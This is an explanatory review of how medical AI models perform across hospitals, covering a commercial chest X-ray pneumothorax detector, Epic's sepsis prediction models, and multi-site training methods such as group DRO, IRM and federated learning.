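In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a product of the Istanbul company HeviAI, as a hospital would receive it, with the threshold at its default of 0.50. The software was trained on more than 300,000 films. The researchers applied it to 940 patients at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. All the authors list hospital or university affiliations.

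Only 21 of the 940 patients had a pneumothorax. The software found 19 of them and raised 21 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 48%. The confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 71% to 97%, so the result is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 3% to 29%.

The cases were spread very unevenly.

| Hospital | Patients | With a pneumothorax |
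|---|---|---|
| Acibadem Maslak, Istanbul | 299 | 0 |
| Ege University, Izmir | 250 | 17 |
| Hacettepe University, Ankara | 312 | 1 |
| Tokuda, Sofia | 79 | 3 |

Basar and colleagues report that sensitivity ranged from 88% to 100% between hospitals and that the difference was statistically significant, but their counts don't support the claim of significance. The 88% must be from Izmir, where the software found 15 of 17 cases, so both missed cases were there. Izmir is also the most likely place for two misses if the software works equally well everywhere. The PPV ranged from 0% to 100%, but no alert in Istanbul could have been right because nobody there had a pneumothorax. They call the comparisons between hospitals exploratory.

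The evidence that performance differed between hospitals is better for more common findings. For consolidation, a cloudy area where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, specificity ranged from 73% to 92%. For fluid around the lung, sensitivity ranged from 69% to 91%. It is unclear from the study whether these differences came from the patients, the machines or the local radiologists who set the correct answers. Whatever the cause, a good average over four hospitals may not describe performance at any one of them.

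### How the reference standard changes the result

Each of the four studies used different films and a different reference standard, which is the method researchers use to decide who really has the disease.

| Study | Training films | Test films | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One hospital for each model | Public collections from the other two hospitals | Software reading radiologists' reports |
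| *Deep Learning Systems for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* | NIH and Stanford combined | Selected cases and controls from six datasets | Two radiologists in agreement |
| Mass General Brigham | More than 750,000 | 435 with a pneumothorax and 550 without, from four hospitals | Up to three chest radiologists |
| Basar and colleagues | More than 300,000 | 940 patients who also had a CT scan | CT, if the pneumothorax was also visible on the X-ray |

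CT shows small pockets of air that an X-ray can miss. Basar and colleagues confirmed each pneumothorax with a CT scan taken within two days of the X-ray, then counted only the cases that radiologists considered visible on the X-ray. In an earlier test they cite, another commercial product, Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, had an AUC of about 0.80 for pneumothorax when checked against CT within 24 hours.

The gap between 0.80 and the 0.979 in Boston doesn't mean that Lunit's product is worse. When a test counts every pneumothorax on CT, software scores lower for missing air that may not be visible on the X-ray. A test based on radiologists' readings of the X-ray alone leaves those cases out and usually produces a higher figure. Basar and colleagues cite another study in which the same product scored higher when researchers counted only abnormalities that radiologists had also reported on the X-ray.

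A hospital can use radiologists' readings as the reference standard if it wants software to find films that a radiologist would call positive, but it needs CT or later records to know how many patients with a collapsed lung the software will miss. When comparing two hospitals, using the same standard at both matters more than which standard is used, because a difference in standards can look like a difference in the model's performance.

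Selection also affected the Turkish and Bulgarian results. Doctors order CT for patients whose condition worries them or is unclear, so these patients differ from chest X-ray patients in general. The researchers also excluded 26 patients who had surgery, moved to intensive care or had another major event between the two scans. Some of them may have been the patients who most needed a fast alert.

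### What the results mean for a queue of X-rays

A triage device can be useful even if half its alerts are wrong. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting for a radiologist and 2.2% show a pneumothorax, as in the study by Basar and colleagues. With the sensitivity and specificity they measured, the software would flag about four X-rays, two of them correctly. The radiologist would then see a flagged pneumothorax within the first four X-rays, rather than halfway through the queue on average.

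With the Boston figures, the software would flag about ten films, and two of those flags would again be correct. The PPV would be about 21%, compared with about 90% in the Boston study, where 44% of films were positive. Because of the lower specificity, radiologists would reach the last flagged film a few minutes later, which matters little in a long queue. In a department that reads every film within minutes, neither product would save much time.

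None of the four studies measured how long patients waited. According to Innolitics, the FDA filing for the Annalise device includes a bench test of turnaround time on 621 cases, but it can't measure how quickly radiologists in a busy hospital respond to an alert. Basar and colleagues say that their study can't establish whether triage works, and the Boston researchers call for tests of the effect on workflow and patients.

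Staff could easily overlook a loss of sensitivity in such a queue. If a hospital takes 100 films a day and sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the software misses about three more cases a week. Alerts fall only from about 4.2 to 3.8 a day, because more than half of them were already false alarms. When a radiologist eventually finds a missed case, the worklist does not show that the software should have flagged it.

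## Sepsis models in hospital records, 2021 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A widely used model comes from Epic Systems, which also sells the electronic record system that supplies the model's data. The model uses laboratory results, vital signs and medicines instead of images, so there is no marker printed on an image to reveal the hospital. But the records also contain staff decisions, which differ between hospitals.

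### How a record carries local practice

A test result appears in the record only if somebody ordered the test. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis, so the order itself is evidence of sepsis, whatever the result. Suppose staff at one hospital order it in the first hour for 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of other patients. An order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 12. At a second hospital, lactate is part of the routine blood tests, and staff order it for 90% of patients with sepsis and 60% of the others. An order there multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A model from the first hospital would overestimate the risk of most new arrivals at the second.

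Hospitals also differ in how soon they run blood tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model in four US health systems. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. Some of the difference may come from how many patients already had sepsis on arrival.

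Even the sepsis label depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used in that study, a patient has sepsis only if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics, which marks a possible infection, and the patient's organ function declines. A patient whose infection is never treated doesn't count as a case, and a hospital that gives antibiotics more readily may record more sepsis than another with similar patients.

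### Antibiotics as a predictor

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00, takes a culture and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's next score, at 10:15, enough to trigger an alert. At 14:00 the blood results show failing kidneys, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. A test that compares the time of the alert with the time the patient met the definition would count this as almost four hours' warning, although the doctor had ordered antibiotics 15 minutes before the alert.

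This alert is correct but comes too late to help, like a pneumothorax alert on a film that already shows a chest drain. Researchers can check for this problem by discarding every score from after treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that did this for the first version of the model. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so before treatment began, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

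### The first version at Michigan

Epic built the first version on 405,000 encounters (single visits or stays) in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression, like SORT, but with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the proprietary sepsis model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations but identified only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

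Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one who could have been treated sooner because of the alert.

The fall in AUC can't all be due to the change of hospital, because the definition of sepsis also changed. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, senior author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened.

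Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, supports him. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, equal to the top of Epic's range. The patients also differed, so this doesn't prove that the definition caused the gap at Michigan. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study.

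### Nine hospitals in one network

A study that applies one definition at several hospitals avoids much of this difficulty. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023) did so at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the separate results from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

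| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common and best at the two where it was rarest, although the hospitals in between don't follow the pattern. Hospitals where sepsis is more common probably have sicker patients. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

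The same difficulty can arise between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 study at a single institution, found that 95.1% of the variables it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Departments with fewer patients also tend to have fewer significant results, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Only lactate had a consistent link with sepsis in all nine departments.

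### The 2026 meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues pooled the nine hospitals' results with two from Michigan (the 2021 study and the one by Kamran and colleagues). The pooled AUC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. None of the 11 results reached 0.76. The pool did not include the AUC of 0.83 that Cull and colleagues found.

The results also varied between studies, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance (the review's I² was 99.7%). With almost a million encounters, even small differences would produce a high I², so the range of AUCs, from 0.54 to 0.72, better shows how much hospitals differ.

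The interval from 0.61 to 0.70 is for the average AUC, and a single hospital could easily fall outside it. A rough calculation from the spread of the 11 results gives a likely range of 0.50 to 0.79 for the AUC at another hospital. That range may be too narrow, because the results come from only one network and one university health system.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory and MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. All four had tuned the model before using it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

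| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters flagged (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

These AUCs broadly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2. The differences between sites may partly reflect where sepsis began, because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 71.5% of cases at Emory and 60.3% at MetroHealth, compared with 38.9% at Michigan and 44.2% in Oregon.

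Emory and MetroHealth also had many short visits, with a median length of about five hours. A model can easily rank patients who soon go home below patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 across all encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Its AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Doctors on a ward should therefore not expect the 0.92 from MetroHealth to apply to their patients.

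### Copying a threshold from another hospital

If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would also flag patients with scores between 14 and 37, so its sensitivity would rise above 60% and staff would receive more alerts. Copying Emory's threshold of 37 would lower Michigan's sensitivity below 60% and reduce the number of alerts. The size of each change depends on how many patients at the site score between the two thresholds, which the study's main results do not include.

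A score of 30 may not mean the same thing at two hospitals, because it does not represent a 30% risk and each hospital had tuned its own copy of the model on different patients.

A vendor's suggested threshold has the same weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. That threshold would give a sensitivity below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three sites, where it would also produce more alerts than the table shows.

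### A higher AUC with a lower PPV

The model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than in Oregon (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower PPV (0.20 against 0.26), because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Per 1,000 encounters, MetroHealth had 18 patients with sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them and about 43 patients without it. Oregon had 64 patients with sepsis, and the model flagged 38 of them and about 109 patients without it. Oregon therefore had more than twice as many false alarms but more than three times as many correct alerts.

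If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, MetroHealth's PPV would be about 48% if sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, and Oregon's would be about 9% if sepsis were as rare there as at MetroHealth. A hospital that chose a model by its PPV elsewhere could therefore be misled by a difference in how common sepsis is.

### Whether local tuning caused the improvement

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But local tuning was only one of several changes. Epic had also replaced the regression with decision trees and trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, the definition used in the test. Version 1 had been trained on billing codes, which put it at a disadvantage.

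Version 2 may have had another advantage, because staff saw its alerts but not those of version 1, which ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Sepsis was no more common after the switch than before it, which suggests this effect was small.

The researchers say they can't judge an untuned version 2, because all four sites had tuned theirs. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy at three hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once. That is within the range of the tuned copies, so tuning may add little at some hospitals. But their patients were different, and they measured organ failure with a simpler score. Running tuned and untuned copies on the same patients would show how much tuning adds.

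Responding to the meta-analysis, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site. The first point is correct, and all 11 sepsis results came from version 1. However, more than 100 organizations still used that version in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2.

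The evidence only partly supports the second point. The gap between the best and worst sites was 0.10 for version 2, down from 0.19 for version 1, but the study can't show that tuning was the reason. The study still found high variability and recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

### Version 2 before doctors act

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

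Dutta and colleagues found that, under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The drop could mean that the model relies on lactate tests. But PPV averaged across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the remaining group. If those patients were also sicker, they would have been harder to rank.

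### The same scores under three definitions

The definition of sepsis can change a model's test results even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
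|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest AUC is nearly as large as the 0.10 between Michigan and MetroHealth.

The model's AUC was highest when sepsis was defined by SEP-1, even though the model had been trained on Sepsis-3. But its PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, at about 11% with a threshold of 9, compared with about 7% under SEP-1 and 6% under Adult Sepsis Event. More patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, so more of the alerts counted as correct.

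### Counting hospitalizations or predictions

Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays two days receives nearly 200. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospitalizations in two ways.

Each hospitalization first received a single score, which was the patient's highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient did not have sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every correct one.

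They then tested the scores hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. An alert three days before sepsis counts as false in this analysis, whereas the first analysis ignores it.

Other studies found a smaller difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 over eight hours. The method of averaging may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, so the model could not score better by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common (nearly three-quarters of their cases began within 12 hours). Their copy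 of the model was also untuned.

Many hospitals let staff mute alerts temporarily. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the average AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that muting after early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to the start of sepsis. That risk is real, but the simulation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who has seen the first alert may keep watching the patient while later alerts are muted.

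## Whether training on several hospitals solves the problem

If a model depends too much on one hospital's equipment and habits, an obvious remedy is to train it on data from several hospitals. Researchers first pooled the data, then changed the training objective, and later trained across hospitals without sharing records. They also tried large pretrained networks and a separate model for each hospital. Most of their tests took place at hospitals that had supplied training data, so there is less evidence about new hospitals than one might expect from the number of studies.

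### Why pooling can help or harm

The text label printed by one hospital's portable X-ray machines can help a network predict pneumonia in that hospital's films. If a developer adds films from nine hospitals whose machines print no label, few of the films carry it, and using it improves the network's predictions only a little. Cloudy areas in the lungs are a sign of pneumonia at all ten hospitals, so the network learns to rely more on them.

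However, a large network can tell the hospitals apart, so it can learn a separate rule for each. For example, it can use the label on films from the first hospital and ignore it elsewhere. Pooling therefore makes a local clue less useful on average, but the network can still use it.

Pooling data can also give the model a new clue, because if a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, a patient's hospital helps predict the disease. Zech and colleagues showed this by shifting the balance of pneumonia cases between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

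The strength of this clue depends on which hospitals the developer combines. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the share of films labelled as pneumothorax in the four main public collections: 9.25% at Stanford, 4.66% at the NIH, 4.19% in Boston and 0.31% in Spain. At these rates, a program that predicted pneumothorax from the hospital alone would have an AUC of about 0.67 on the Stanford and Spanish films together, but only 0.51 on the NIH and Boston films.

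### Chest X-rays from two hospitals instead of one

Compton and colleagues used these four collections to measure the effect of adding a second hospital's films to the training data. They trained one network on films from a single hospital and another on films from that hospital and a second hospital, then tested both on new films from both hospitals. With 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding", this gave 108 comparisons.

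They divided the test films into four groups, those of diseased and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy in the group where it was lowest. This measure shows when a network fails to recognise diseased patients at one hospital, even if its average accuracy is high.

The second network had lower worst-group accuracy than the first in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though it had trained on films from both test hospitals and the first had trained on films from only one.

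| Training data from two hospitals | Comparisons in which the worst group did worse than with one hospital |
|---|---|
| All films | 43% |
| Reduced to the number of films from one hospital | 51% |
| Prevalence made equal | 27% |
| Prevalence made equal and number of films held constant | 16% |

The first two rows show that part of the benefit of a second hospital comes simply from having more films. The last two rows suggest that unequal prevalence causes much of the harm.

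A further check supports this explanation. A network that uses the hospital as a clue should do better on diseased patients at the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients at the hospital where it is rare, and worse on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which adding the second hospital's data hurt performance.

Some of the loss may instead come from the cut-off for calling a film positive. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the share of positive films in training, so the network gives lower scores everywhere and misses more patients at a fixed cut-off. A hospital could partly correct this by lowering its cut-off. But lower scores everywhere would tend to affect both pairs of groups in the same direction, so they don't explain the pattern in the 37 comparisons as well as a shortcut does.

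The effect of adding a second hospital's data also depends on the disease. It almost always improved worst-group accuracy for enlarged hearts but often lowered it for pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varies widely between hospitals. The researchers suggest that networks rely more on signs of which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to see, but say that differences in labelling could also be responsible.

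Removing the clue from the images would be difficult. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four collections a film came from, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from its centre. The networks were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They separated Boston and Stanford films from NIH and Spanish ones with 99.6% accuracy. A patch that small contains no marker and hardly any anatomy, so the clue probably lies in how each hospital or research team produced and processed the images.

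### Equal prevalence and its cost

The researchers made the prevalence equal by removing healthy films from the hospital with less disease. This did better than ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm. In 33 of those 45, it also did better than training on one hospital.

Equalizing prevalence across hospitals means discarding data. Only about 310 of the 100,000 Spanish films have a pneumothorax label. To match Stanford's prevalence, a developer would have to keep only those 310 and about 3,000 healthy films, discarding about 97% of the collection. Ordinary pooling had helped in 61 comparisons, and equalizing prevalence made the result worse in 26 of them. The researchers did not test keeping every film and weighting some more than others.

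All these tests used hospitals that had supplied X-rays for training. A network trained on two hospitals' data could do worse than a single-hospital network on the worst-performing group at those hospitals and still do better at a third. For instance, the jointly trained pneumonia network of 2018 seemed to do better in Indiana than either single-hospital network. Compton and colleagues therefore show that adding a second hospital's data can hurt performance where the developer already has data, but they don't show how often it would help at a new hospital.

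### Choosing which hospitals to add

A developer might avoid the harm by choosing similar hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen tested this in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), using records from 12 US hospitals and models that predicted deaths in intensive care. They usually trained the models on 1,500 patients per hospital and tested them on 400.

Adding patients from hospital 443 to the training data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sometimes another hospital's data worked better than a hospital's own. At hospital 73, a model trained only on patients from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own patients.

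That result may be partly due to chance. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so a test group of 400 would include about eight deaths. Each comparison is an average of 25 runs, which reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

To measure how different two hospitals were, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their patients apart. The more easily it did so, the worse a model from one hospital tended to perform at the other. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the drop in performance. A hospital therefore can't assume that data from demographically similar patients will suit it.

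The classifier's score was a useful but imprecise predictor of the change in AUC. The correlation was −0.30, which leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals' data also reduced accuracy in the worst-performing demographic group from 75% to 50%. The researchers think this was probably because the groups were small.

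These experiments again measured performance at a hospital whose records were already in the training data. They help a hospital decide which other hospitals' records to add to its own, but a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals can't choose training data that resembles all of them.

### Training for the worst-off hospital

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a hospital with few patients has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the error of the group that is doing worst. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, and let the loss ℓ be the penalty for a wrong prediction on image *x* with diagnosis *y*. If P_g describes the patients in group *g*, training looks for

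min over θ of { max over g of E_(x,y)~P_g [ℓ(θ; x, y)] }

E is the average loss within one group. The inner step finds the group with the highest average loss, and the outer step changes the model to reduce that loss.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 at three equally large hospitals, and another has a loss of 0.45 at each. The first is better under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss (0.40 versus 0.45), but the second is better under group DRO, which minimizes the worst hospital's loss (0.45 versus 0.8).

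Group DRO fails when a network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where a network learned to recognise hair colour from photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. Its worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorisation, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

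The choice of groups matters as much as the method. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by both the label and the misleading feature, so blond men formed their own group. The equivalent for X-rays would be to put diseased and healthy patients at each hospital in separate groups. If each hospital is a single group, a network can still lower its loss at every hospital by learning the local prevalence, and group DRO then does not discourage it from using the hospital to make predictions.

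The method also protects only against changes in the proportions of its training groups. A new hospital with an unfamiliar scanner isn't a combination of the old ones, so a low worst-case loss in training doesn't guarantee good performance there.

### Looking for signs that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims more directly at making models work at new hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed it as a way to find predictors that stay valid when conditions change. A network turns an image into a set of features, and a classifier weighs them to make a prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines the features as acceptable if the same classifier is the best possible one at every training site.

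For example, the best classifier for one hospital would give a large weight to the printed label from the portable machine, and the best classifier for another would ignore it, so no single classifier would be best at both. The best weight for a cloudy area in the lung may be about the same at each hospital. Training penalises features like the label and keeps features like the cloudy area.

The test of invariance is harder to use when prevalence differs between hospitals. The same cloudy area indicates a higher risk where pneumonia is common, so the best classifier differs between hospitals even if it uses only the lungs. A developer would have to equalise prevalence or correct for it before the test could separate real signs from local ones. The method also can't rule out a shortcut that works at every training hospital, such as relying on the presence of a chest drain.

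### Tumour images from a hospital left out

The benchmark Camelyon17-WILDS allowed a direct test of these methods at a new hospital. It contains small images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, and the model must recognise tumour tissue. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 images from three hospitals, and the external test set has 85,054 from another. Half of the images in each set show a tumour, so differences in prevalence do not affect the comparison. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

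*WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a model with ordinary pooled training was 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate at the left-out hospital. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, despite training on images from three hospitals. None of the special methods did better than pooled training at the left-out hospital.

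| Training method | Accuracy at the left-out hospital | Standard deviation between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 70.3% | 6.4 points |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points |
| CORAL, which makes the features' averages and correlations similar across hospitals | 59.5% | 7.7 points |

The results varied so much from run to run that the small difference between ordinary pooling and group DRO means little. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the internal test images came from the same 30 slides as the training images, which probably made that test too easy. The external images came from only ten slides. Newer networks may do better than those tested in 2020, but the results show that a model trained on data from three hospitals can still perform much worse at a fourth.

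### Predicting antibiotic resistance at four medical centres

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling and group DRO on patient records. Its models predict whether an antibiotic will work against an infection, which doctors otherwise wait one to three days to find out. The data included 7.3 million laboratory results from Stanford, East Carolina University Health, UT Southwestern in Dallas and Mass General Brigham in Boston.

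Models trained only at Stanford performed unevenly elsewhere. Among those for inpatients' urine infections, the vancomycin model had the largest drop, with its AUC falling from 0.838 to 0.738 at East Carolina. Models trained on data from all four centres had a median AUC of 0.765 for the same type of infection, across seven antibiotics and the four centres.

The improvement over Stanford-only training is hard to measure because the tests used different patients. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, the Stanford-only models were tested on the centre's whole collection, with a median of 18,869 cultures per test. The pooled models were tested only on patients held back from training, with a median of 3,729. Because the pooled models had been trained on other Boston patients, their test there was internal, while the test of the Stanford-only models was external.

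Pooling and group DRO can be compared more directly, because both used the same test patients. The median AUC at Mass General Brigham was 0.720 with pooling and 0.711 with group DRO. Group DRO is meant to improve results at the worst-performing centre, and it may not have helped because no centre was far behind. The pooled models' median AUC ranged only from 0.691 to 0.715 between centres.

Including each patient's centre as an input to the pooled model changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. The centre may add little useful information, or the records may already indicate it through features such as which tests doctors order.

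Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained ordinary models on three centres at a time and checked the predicted risks at the fourth, but they did not test group DRO this way. On average, the ordinary models' predictions differed from the observed rates of resistance by 4.4 percentage points. Correcting for the fourth centre's prevalence reduced this to 3.3 points and helped in 15 of 20 cases. The correction used the prevalence in the test data, whereas a hospital using the model would have to rely on earlier figures.

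### Training without sharing records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from combining their records. In federated training, each hospital keeps its records, trains its own copy of a model on them, and sends only the model's adjustable numbers to a central server. The server takes a weighted average of the copies and returns it to the hospitals as the starting point for the next round. The hospitals must still agree on how to record each test and treatment, so that the same input means the same thing at every hospital.

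In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 122,251 intensive-care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained their event model to predict the next event in a stay's sequence of laboratory results, drugs and other events. Simple classifiers then used the model's summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. For comparison, they used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees.

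The table gives the average AUC over the 12 outcomes. The results in bold are from models tested at the hospital where they were trained.

| Model | Trained at | Tested in Chicago | Tested at Northwestern | Tested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event model | Chicago | **0.801** | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Event model | Northwestern | 0.776 | **0.809** | 0.790 |
| Event model | Boston | 0.784 | 0.784 | **0.821** |
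| Event model | All three, pooled | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| LightGBM | Chicago | **0.787** | 0.730 | 0.685 |
| LightGBM | Northwestern | 0.723 | **0.793** | 0.707 |
| LightGBM | Boston | 0.707 | 0.735 | **0.800** |
| LightGBM | All three, pooled | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.797 |

Pooling gave each hospital's model records from two more hospitals to learn from, but it raised the event model's mean AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816, and LightGBM's by only 0.002. Gains this small would make little difference to a hospital with tens of thousands of its own records.

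The event model's performance fell much less than LightGBM's when it moved to another hospital, by 0.025 on average compared with 0.079. But the comparison may favour the event model. Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the final classifiers on the training patients of "each dataset", which seems to mean that they used patients from the hospital being tested. If so, the event model was partly adjusted to that hospital and LightGBM wasn't, so the smaller drop doesn't show how the event model would perform at a hospital with no labelled patients.

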